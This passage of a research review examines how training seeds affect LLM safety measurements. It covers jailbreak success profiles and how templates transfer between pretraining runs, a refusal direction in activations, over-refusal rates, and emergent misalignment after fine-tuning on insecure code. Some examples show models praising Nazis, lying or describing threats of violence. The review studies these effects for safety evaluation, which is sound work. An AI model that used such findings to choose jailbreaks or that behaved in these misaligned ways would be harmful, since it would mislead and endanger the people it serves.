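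The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so extra money should go to more runs and not to more responses per run.

For a cheap case, assume that a LoRA run takes one GPU-hour at \$2 and that a response costs \$0.001 to generate and judge. Rental prices vary, so these figures are only illustrative. Assume also that the compliance rate is about 20%, which gives $\sigma_w^2 = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and that runs differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, which gives $\sigma_b^2 = 0.0025$. Then

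$$m^* = \sqrt{2{,}000 \times 64} \approx 358.$$

A budget of \$100 pays for 42 such runs, which give a standard error of 0.84 points for the average. Ten runs with 8,000 responses each would also cost \$100, but the standard error would be 1.6 points. The exact value of $m$ matters little, since either 100 or 1,000 responses per run would give a standard error of about 0.9 points for the same budget.

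Pretraining greatly increases the compute needed for each run relative to testing. For a model with one billion parameters, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports about 745 hours on H200 GPUs for a pretraining run and 29.9 for post-training. Generating and judging 20 responses to each of 6,226 prompts took 1.87 hours. One run therefore takes as much GPU time as 52 million responses. With the same variances as in the LoRA case, $m^*$ is about 57,000 responses, which take less than one GPU-hour. A budget of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough for 12 runs, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing the test to 1,000 responses would save about 0.1% of the budget, which isn't enough for another run.

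Using a shorter test to save money can obscure the differences between expensive training runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each and tried a published method for shrinking a benchmark to 100 selected questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 points with all 10,042 questions to 2.06 with the selected 100. Most of the spread on the short test must therefore come from the choice of questions.

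The same derivation gives the best number of post-training seeds per base model if $C$ is now the cost of pretraining and $c$ is the cost of post-training and testing one model. In the jailbreak study, $C$ is 23 times $c$, and the variance from post-training seeds is about 0.6 times the variance from pretraining runs, so the best number is $\sqrt{23 \times 0.6}$, or about four. This estimate is rough because both variances have wide intervals.

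### What replicate runs have cost

Madaan and colleagues trained each model on 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds each. Each run took about 15,300 GPU-hours, and all ten took about 153,000. At an assumed \$2 per GPU-hour, each run would cost about \$31,000. At the same price, one of the billion-parameter pretraining runs in the jailbreak study would cost about \$1,500, and post-training and testing one model would cost about \$64.

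The jailbreak study used 11,397 GPU-hours in total. About 600 of these went to checks and test runs, and about 360 to jobs that didn't finish, so a budget should leave room for both. Post-training each model initially took 66 GPU-hours, much of it spent exchanging data between GPUs rather than computing. Changing how the GPUs divided the work reduced this to 29.8. The team also tried running two training jobs at once on the same GPUs, but no version met the team's limits on GPU time and on changes in the training loss. A speed-up can alter the models, so an experimenter should finalize the software before training the replicates, or retrain any that were trained before a change.

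Most researchers can avoid the pretraining cost by using runs that others have released. The main suites, together with Madaan's ten runs for comparison, are:

| Suite | Runs | Model size | What the seeds vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT-Base (12 layers) | Starting weights and data order together |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14M to 410M parameters | Both together, plus three runs for each alone at 160M |
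| DataDecide | 3 for each of 25 corpora at 14 sizes | 4M to 1B parameters | Both together |
| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7B parameters | Starting weights only |

Each MultiBERTs run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. For five of the runs, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints. PolyPythias has 154 checkpoints per run, so it is better for studying when runs diverge. A new seed in PolyPythias changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

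DataDecide has the largest released models and is the only one of these suites that compares many corpora. However, only its billion-parameter models have three complete runs. At other sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs after 25% of the planned compute, so comparing all three seeds requires checkpoints from that point or earlier. The seven-billion-parameter models would be the most useful for current work, but van der Wal and colleagues note that those models' checkpoints are not public.

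These suites consist of base models, so researchers have to post-train them before testing how a chat model refuses. The jailbreak team has done this for DataDecide and released the resulting models, along with the judge's labels for each prompt.

### What cheaper designs leave out

Small models make it possible to vary every seed. DataDecide trains on 100 tokens per parameter, so pretraining compute grows with the square of model size, and a model with 150 million parameters needs about 2% of the compute of one with a billion. Using a smaller model reduces compute much less for post-training and testing, which in the jailbreak study took 16 GPU-hours per model at the smaller size and 32 at the larger.

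The spread between small models may not match the spread between large ones. The PolyPythias outliers appeared only at the largest size, with no sign of them in forty smaller runs. Small models may also lack the behaviour being studied. On several of the harder PolyPythias benchmarks, every model scored about as well as random guessing, so those scores can't show whether seeds affect the ability being tested. Magnusson and colleagues found that when one of two training corpora gave better results at 150 million parameters, it also did so at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. That supports using small models to compare average accuracy, but it isn't evidence that they can be used to predict how much a disposition varies between runs.

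Fine-tuning one base model with LoRA leaves out all variation from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues chose LoRA because fully fine-tuning models with 7 and 11 billion parameters takes so many resources, and they called pretraining the same model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic". The amount that results vary across seeds could also differ between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because some of LoRA's added matrices start at random. They compared the average of their LoRA seeds with the original, fully fine-tuned models, which is a sensible check on the typical result, but one original model can't show whether full fine-tuning would vary as much.

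Branching from a late checkpoint leaves out variation in the starting weights and in most of the data order. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) branched a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on separate sets of data. The three branches together used at most 30% as much compute as one full run. Their average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

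This small number is easy to overinterpret. Averaging over ten benchmarks hides some of the variation, and on a single benchmark of common-sense questions the scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Three branches also give only a very rough estimate of spread. More importantly, the branches leave out variation from early training, which Kwok's experiments suggest could be large. The branches also trained on different text instead of the same text in a different order, so they aren't strict replicates, though they do estimate how much the end of training can change a score.

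Reusing several released base models from one recipe keeps the variation from pretraining and saves most of the compute. The 75 DataDecide models in the jailbreak study would have taken about 56,000 GPU-hours to pretrain again, while post-training and testing the main set of models took 4,970. The number of released runs limits this approach, because extra post-training seeds can't replace missing base models. DataDecide offers three runs per corpus, and developers of large models usually release only one.

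## Refusal across pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

Most studies of how refusal varies between runs have changed only the fine-tuning seed, because fine-tuning takes little compute. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how reliably they could measure the loss of refusal after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two public sets of everyday instructions with answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100 checkpoints. For another 50, they fine-tuned Llama on the same instructions with answers it had written itself.

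Each checkpoint responded to 440 harmful requests, and a judge measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning with the original answers always raised this share, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of this gap is probably sampling noise, since the two scores appear to come from responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 responses, the standard error is at most 2 points. With a standard error of 2 points, five identical models would span about 4.6 points on average, and 9 points or more about 1% of the time. But this gap was the most extreme among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, and noise alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of the 20 about one time in five. The example is therefore weaker evidence of a seed effect than it looks. Scores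 also differed between seeds at temperature zero, where the kind of sampling noise Larsen measured is much smaller.

The rise in harmfulness has exceptions too. Llama changed far less when it trained on its own answers, and it became safer after one epoch on its own Dolly answers. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning, possibly because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. Fraser and colleagues describe the two open models as instruction-tuned, but they link to Meta's and Mistral's versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions.

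### Over-refusal and the fine-tuning seed

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They ran three of their recipes with two seeds each and compared the results at up to 12 epochs. The largest gap between seeds was 4.1 points for refusal of propaganda requests and 2.3 points for unsafe responses on general safety tests. The gaps were larger for over-refusal, reaching 8.0 points on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 6.5 points on factual questions written to be similar to the forbidden requests.

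The 8-point gap is the less convincing of the two. It amounts to 20 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores can be as high as 4.5 points. There are 1,539 factual questions, so the standard error there is at most 1.8 points and noise is unlikely to explain the gap. López-Ávila and colleagues call their comparison a sensitivity check, not a robust estimate of variance, but it is enough to show that their largest effects don't depend on the seed. For example, adding harmless questions from near the boundary to the training data cut over-refusal on such questions from 32.9% to 4.2%.

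Over-refusal may look unstable partly because its rates are often closer to 50%, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in percentage points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* includes a test of three models that differed only in the seed used for preference optimization. They refused 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, and 91.2%, 88.3% and 89.9% in a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. The rates span 7.6 percentage points on the first benchmark and 2.9 on the second, but the spans are nearly the same in log-odds, at 0.34 and 0.32.

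Differences of this size also affect attempts to reproduce a published model. Before the main experiment, the team repeated the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2. Their registered plan was to stop if refusal rates differed from those of Ai2's model by more than 3 points on any of seven prompt sources. On one source, the rates differed by 5.2 points. The team broke the plan and continued, partly because two of its own post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same source. A tolerance of 3 points was too strict for a recipe whose results vary this much between seeds.

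### New pretraining runs

The jailbreak study tested what a new pretraining run would change, which none of these comparisons shows. It used the 75 DataDecide models with one billion parameters, three for each of 25 data recipes. The team gave each model the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples, followed by preference optimization. They trained each model this way twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

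The main analysis uses the 3,212 prompts in which the wording around a harmful request is meant to get the model to comply, with 20 responses to each. For every prompt, the team computed the *non-refusal rate*, the share of coherent responses that the judge did not label as refusals. They then correlated these response profiles between models and corrected for sampling noise:

| Models | Same base model | Same data recipe, different pretraining run | Different data recipe |
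|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 recipes, 1B parameters | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| One recipe, 1B | 0.985 | 0.814 | – |
| One recipe, 300M | 0.981 | 0.770 | – |
| One recipe, 150M | 0.988 | 0.784 | – |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which prompts get past a model's refusals. A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation between models in which prompts succeed by 0.173, with a 95% interval of 0.167 to 0.179. Changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. These effects ranked in the same order in each of the 25 data recipes, and a new pretraining run always lowered the correlation by at least 0.145. However, the recipes are variants and mixtures of five large text collections, so a more distinct corpus might have a larger effect.

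These correlations understate how distinctive each run is, because even unrelated models have similar profiles. When the team removed the average effect of each jailbreak template and each harmful request, the difference in correlation between pairs of models that shared a base model and pairs that shared only a recipe rose from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts where this was possible. Much of a pretraining run's effect is therefore on how the model responds to particular combinations of template and request.

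The effect doesn't seem specific to jailbreaks or to one set of safety examples. In one data recipe, sharing a base model raised the correlation from 0.890 to 0.990 on plainly harmful requests, and from 0.851 to 0.988 on harmless ones. Replacing the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with others from public datasets barely changed the drop from a new pretraining run. With the same base models and seeds, the drop was 0.175 with the original examples and 0.178 with the replacements.

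### What a tester can carry over to another run

The correlation of 0.811 has mixed implications for safety testers. Prompts that very often get past one model's refusals usually get past another's too, so a developer can't assume that retraining from scratch will fix a known weakness. The team took the 10% of prompts that most often got past one model's refusals and tried them on a second model. The second model's average non-refusal rate was 93.1% of the first's when it came from another pretraining run on the same data, and 99.4% when the two shared a base model.

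Results for single prompts carry over less well. A prompt that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten did the same on another model with the same base in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model with a different pretraining run and 58.7% for one with a different recipe. Even the same-base figure is well below 100%, probably because many prompts lie close to the nine-in-ten threshold and 20 responses are too few to measure their success rates precisely.

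Rankings of jailbreak templates are even less reliable. The most effective of the 91 templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs that shared a base but had different post-training seeds, and in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Near-ties explain some of these changes, but clear leads reversed too. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model with the same base and 25.3% on a model from another pretraining run. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%. A team that ranks attacks on one checkpoint and defends against only the most effective few could easily choose the wrong ones for the next pretraining run.

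The profiles are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. When the team used them to match the two post-trained versions of each base model, all 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The profiles also identify the data recipe, but much less reliably. Among 50 models whose base model was not in the reference profiles, the method identified the right recipe for 24, compared with 2 expected by chance.

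### How often models comply

Average non-refusal rates show a different pattern. After correcting each model's average for the judge's errors, the team attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed. So the choice of pretraining data substantially affects how often a model complies but has only a small effect on which prompts it complies with.

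The shares are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the base model, and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. The intervals overlap so much that the recipe may not be the largest source, but their lower limits make it unlikely that any of the three is negligible.

Both kinds of seed therefore complicate comparisons between recipes. The reversal rate of 23.4% for recipes compared with one model each is about what the sizes of the errors predict. Suppose the true averages of recipes have a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$, each measured average has a standard error of $\sigma_e$, and both are normally distributed. The chance that two recipes come out in the wrong order is

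$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_R}.$$

With $\sigma_R = 3.5$ points and $\sigma_e = 3.44$ points, the chance of error is about 25%. Using three base models per recipe, with one post-training seed each, lowers $\sigma_e$ to 1.99 points and the chance of error to about 16%. Lowering it to 10% would take about nine base models per recipe.

Three post-training seeds on one base model would help much less, since given the variance shares above, they would lower the standard error only to about 3.0 points.

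### Repeating the same seed

The team tested whether the pretraining seed, which sets both the starting weights and the data order in DataDecide, determines the profile alone. They pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, post-trained each rerun with four seeds, and compared the results with models from the original run. Models from different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore produced only about 18% of the increase in correlation that comes from sharing a base model.

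Even that 18% may not be an effect of the seed. The first rerun correlated almost as strongly with two runs that had other seeds (0.827 and 0.829) as with the original run (0.839), so it may have turned out more typical than the others. On harmless prompts, the three pairs of same-seed runs correlated at 0.793, 0.825 and 0.839, all below the average of 0.851 for runs with different seeds.

The team also pretrained two models that combined the starting weights of one released run with the data order of another. Post-trained models correlated at 0.822 when their base models shared only the starting weights, 0.822 when they shared only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. The 95% intervals for the effect of sharing either one span −0.008 to 0.006, but they account only for the choice of prompts. Leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so these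 four base models alone can't rule out a moderate effect. The same-seed reruns are better evidence that any effect is small, because they share both the starting weights and the data order, yet their correlation is at most 0.03 higher.

Changing a model's seed is enough to change which prompts it is vulnerable to. Rounding differences on the GPUs also alter the course of training, so reusing the seed doesn't guarantee the same vulnerabilities. There is also no evidence that particular starting weights or data orders lead to particular weaknesses. Saying that the seed causes a model's vulnerabilities is therefore misleading. Another laboratory would need the trained base model to reproduce them.

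Rounding differences matter much less in post-training than in pretraining. Repeating post-training with the same seeds left the profiles unchanged apart from sampling noise. The weights ended up about 25% as far apart as with a new post-training seed, compared with 94% for the equivalent test in pretraining. This fits Kwok's finding that small disturbances have much larger effects at the very start of training than later.

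The mechanism of refusal may vary less across runs than the profiles do. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) largely controls whether it refuses. The team found such a direction in twelve models from one data recipe. A direction taken from another pretraining run had almost no effect on a model's refusals. After the team applied a rotation that aligned the two models' activations, that direction had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own. The runs may have learned similar mechanisms that respond to different prompts, although the team cautions that the rotated direction may not be the one the model uses.

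### Limits of the evidence

The largest models in the jailbreak study have one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models. The drop from a new pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The study used only one data recipe at each size, which is too little to extrapolate from. Fehlauer found that the predictions of larger models converge more during pretraining, which gives some reason to expect a smaller effect at larger sizes, but nobody has repeated the experiment at those sizes.

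All the models also belong to one family, with the same architecture and nearly the same post-training, and none went through reinforcement learning. They are fairly easy to jailbreak, with a corrected average non-refusal rate of 28%. In a model that refuses almost everything, the profile would depend on a few unusual prompts, and the correlations could be quite different.

The judge misses many refusals. In an audit of 400 responses from the 150 models, it labelled as compliant 98% of the responses that people labelled as compliant, but people agreed with only 53% of its compliance labels. Correcting for this reduces the drop from a new pretraining run only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.168. On one recipe, the drop was 0.171 with this judge and 0.147 with a second judge.

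Judge errors could more easily distort the measured effect of the data recipe on average refusal rates. If the judge missed refusals more often for some recipes than for others, the measured rates would differ even where the true rates were the same. The audit found no sign of this, but it covered only about 16 responses per recipe, so it could have missed a considerable bias.

The best check on the profile result is the comparison with human labels, which gave a difference of 0.156 between models that shared a base model and models that didn't. One of the two labellers had registered the study's predictions, but the difference was also positive with either labeller's labels alone. The main weakness is that the four labelled models came from only two base models. The check makes it unlikely that the judge created the whole effect, but it can't confirm the effect's size across 25 recipes.

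### The contrast with BERT

The pretraining run affects refusal profiles far more than the fine-tuning seed does, but earlier experiments on BERT-style models gave the opposite result for task predictions. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ten models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times. They found that fine-tuning seeds cause more variance in the predictions of larger models. According to the jailbreak study's summary, they also found that a new pretraining seed adds less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed does.

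One possible reason is that the models were trained differently. Fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a new layer with random weights, and the datasets are often small. Post-training in the jailbreak study added no new weights, and supervised fine-tuning alone used about 866,000 examples. With that much data, training on the examples in two different orders may lead to nearly the same result.

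The type of behaviour could also explain the contrast. A classification task has a correct answer for each item, and fine-tuning pushes every run towards it. The safety examples don't specify how a model should respond to every unusual combination of wording and request, so differences between base models can persist. D'Amour's experiment supports this explanation, because BERT models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar gender associations even after separate fine-tuning. The jailbreak study also cites evidence that changing only the last 1% of the pretraining text alters refusal after identical post-training.

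Researchers could test the two explanations by giving ordinary benchmark questions to the 150 released models. If the models' mistakes also depend more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed, the difference in training probably explains the contrast with BERT. If the seed matters more, refusal depends on pretraining in a way that ordinary task performance does not.

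## Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning across seeds

In the jailbreak study, the post-training seed had little effect on refusal profiles, but post-training used hundreds of thousands of varied examples. The seed might matter more when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow task, because such data don't determine how the model behaves on other subjects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it.

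### How researchers score it

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use the standard scoring method. They ask the model eight harmless open-ended questions and sample 50 answers to each at temperature 1. A judge rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes most gibberish.

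Betley's GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked those questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 preregistered questions was 6%. With 400 answers, a rate of 20% has a standard error of at most 2 points, so two identical runs could easily differ by 5 points.

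In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, two members of Betley's team warn that the strength of emergent misalignment differs between models whose fine-tuning differs only in the seed. They recommend training at least a couple of models for every setup. One GPT-4o run cost them about \$32. They also warn that small changes to the wording of a question can have a large effect, and that OpenAI may change its fine-tuning service at any time.

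When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 20% in the original. The seed may account for some of the drop, but so may a change at OpenAI or a difference in scoring. Separating these causes would take several runs from the same period, all scored the same way.

### Twelve models with two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds (100 and 200) for each dataset. Every run used LoRA and made one pass through 5,400 examples in a little over 40 training steps.

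The test uses 240 sentence beginnings in eight categories, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It works for all 12 models because even base models can complete sentences. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

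The effect size, $\Delta$, is the average score of the secure-code model minus that of the insecure-code model. A positive value means that insecure code did more damage than secure code. The results, with p-values in brackets, were:

| Model | Parameters | Δ, seed 100 | Δ, seed 200 | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06 (<.001) | +4.42 (<.001) | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02 (<.001) | +1.21 (<.001) | both seeds |
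| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 (.051) | +2.06 (<.001) | one seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 (.205) | +2.29 (.010) | one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 (.192) | +1.00 (<.001) | one seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 (.057) | −0.37 (.038) | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 (.287) | +0.18 (.387) | no |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 (.289) | +0.24 (.376) | no |
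| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 (.274) | +0.28 (.265) | no |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 (.732) | +0.35 (.299) | no |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 (.151) | −0.48 (.653) | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | +0.07 (.853) | – | no |

Two models showed the effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one. The paper's text gives the number of unaffected models as six, but its main table shows seven. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which can't be classified because it has no result for seed 200.

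### Testing whether two seeds differ

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the three models with a significant result on only one seed as inconsistent across seeds, but this pattern doesn't show that the two runs differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value on seed 100 was 0.051, and a slightly smaller one would have put the model in the consistent group.

If both runs of a model have the same true effect, and the test has a 50% chance of detecting it in each, exactly one of the two results will be significant half the time. Even with an 80% chance of detection, this happens 32% of the time.

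A direct test compares the two effects with each other instead of comparing each with zero:

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{200} - \Delta_{100}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{100}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{200}^2}},$$

where SE is the standard error of each effect. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. The standard errors can be estimated from the p-values. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base they come to 1.06 and 0.89, so the difference of 0.95 has a standard error of 1.38 and $z$ is only 0.7. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the second p-value is given only as below 0.001. If the standard error was the same on both seeds, $z$ is about 1.5 for the Llama model and 1.8 for the Qwen model. None of the three shows a significant difference between seeds.

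DeepSeek-V3.1, which Schreiber and Goldstein class as consistent, has the largest gap between seeds in the table, at 1.36 points. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they class as unaffected, had an effect of +0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other. The $z$ for this difference is 2.8, the largest we can calculate from the p-values. If no seeds differed, at least one of nine such comparisons would be this extreme about 4% of the time, so the difference may well be real, though it is small, at 0.7 points on a ten-point scale.

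The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base result also seems to rest on few scores. Two sets of 720 scores between 0 and 10 can't give a standard error above 0.26, yet the p-values imply a standard error of about 1. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded some completions that were code, and a base model trained on code may have produced many of these. If that is the reason, a few dozen scores may have decided whether this model counted as affected.

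A better test would compare the two insecure-code models directly. Each $\Delta$ depends on two training runs, one on insecure code and one on secure code, so a gap in $\Delta$ between seeds could come entirely from the secure-code models. A better test would also pair the scores by prompt, so that differences between prompts don't inflate the standard errors.

More completions would settle whether these two runs differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.95 would take roughly 17 times as much data. Estimating how much other runs would vary takes more seeds. As calculated earlier, an effect that neither of two runs shows could still appear in up to 78% of runs. If both runs show it, as with DeepSeek-V3.1, the recipe can produce misalignment, but the true share of affected runs could be as low as 22%. Two seeds can therefore show that a result is not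 unique to one run, but they are too few to label a model immune or inconsistent.

### Onset and endpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code model. They call this the safe step. They also measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then:

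| Model | Safe step, seed 100 | Task learned | Safe step, seed 200 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 93.3% | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 96.6% | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | – | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | – | – | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | – | – | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, models had learned 93% of the task at the safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

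The right time to stop may depend on the seed, though. The two Qwen3-235B runs ended training with nearly the same effect (1.02 and 1.21), but stopping both at step 24 would have produced one model with no detectable misalignment and one that was significantly misaligned. Stopping them after they had learned the same share of the task would not have removed this difference, since one run was still safe when it had learned 97% of the task and the other was last safe at 75%.

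Timing could also explain why the three models showed the effect on only one seed. In the affected runs, the effect became significant after step 28, 32 or 36 of about 40. A second run that developed in the same way but slightly more slowly would not have reached significance before training ended. Training the other seed for longer would test this and take little compute compared with adding new models.

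The safe steps have the same weakness as the classification, because they depend on when a p-value crosses 0.05. A noisy score at one checkpoint can move the safe step considerably. Plotting $\Delta$ against training steps for both seeds, with error bars, would show whether one curve really rises earlier.

The seeds also seem to affect the order in which a model learns things. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They distinguish cases in which the model masters the coding task before it becomes less truthful from cases in which both happen together. They discuss the second pattern as a trait of two models, but each of these showed it on only one seed:

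| Model | Seed | Last step before truthfulness fell | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 32 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 20 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 3 | 5.9% |

Early stopping would therefore have preserved truthfulness in only one of each model's two runs. These are the most striking differences between seeds in the paper, although they too depend on a significance threshold.

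A checkpoint can also pass the test but be misaligned in other circumstances. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two early-stopped models system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) that encouraged bad behaviour. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the model trained on secure code. So for this model, the change had probably begun before the safe step. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like its secure-code counterpart under the most hostile prompt.

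*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Two runs could therefore both score near zero on the standard questions but differ when the prompt resembles the training data.

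Dubiński and colleagues used three seeds for each mixture. On some individual questions, misalignment seemed to peak at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fall, so they trained six seeds at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The confidence intervals at the peak and the trough still did not overlap. Adding seeds where a result looks odd is a sensible use of a budget, provided researchers report all of them.

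### Datasets with stronger effects

Insecure code is a fairly weak cause of emergent misalignment in most open models. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. But the test overlaps with this training data, because both concern people's safety. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in all nine models fine-tuned, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with every dataset tried. Even a model with one billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects of insecure code only above 200 billion parameters, but that threshold evidently doesn't hold for other data.

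The effect is also easy to reproduce in some large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in all four models tested. One of these was Qwen3-235B, which is also one of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found were affected on both seeds.

This suggests that the seed is most likely to determine whether a model counts as misaligned when the dataset is barely strong enough to affect it. Yang and Park similarly found in their fine-tuning runs that seeds mattered most for base models on the borderline of generalizing. Even when the dataset clearly affects every run, the strength of the effect may vary.

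### Learning-rate schedules and repeated phases

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train a model on harmful data without making it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the *learning-rate schedule*, which sets how large the updates are at each point in training. The rate fell smoothly in some runs, fell and then restarted in others, and rose and fell in cycles in others. If training can end in several distinct solutions, different schedules might lead to different ones.

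In general, the better a run had learned the harmful advice, the worse its answers were on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for runs that broke this pattern by having a lower training loss than another run and yet better alignment. Their *Max Score Difference* is the largest such advantage among all pairs of runs. If $L$ is a run's training loss and $s$ its average alignment score from 0 to 100, then

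$$D = \max_{A,B:\; L_A < L_B} (s_A - s_B).$$

On Betley's initial set of 24 questions, $D$ was 16 to 17 points. This may overstate the difference between solutions, because $D$ shrank as the number of questions grew. On a separate set of harmfulness questions, $D$ for harmlessness scores was 15.7 points with 24 questions, 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no schedule had led to a meaningfully better solution.

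The maximum difference over many pairs of runs is the gap between the luckiest run and the unluckiest, so it will be positive even if all runs are equally aligned. Adding questions makes each average more precise and so reduces the maximum. The correlation between training loss and harmlessness score rose from 0.45 with 24 harmfulness questions to 0.75 with 320.

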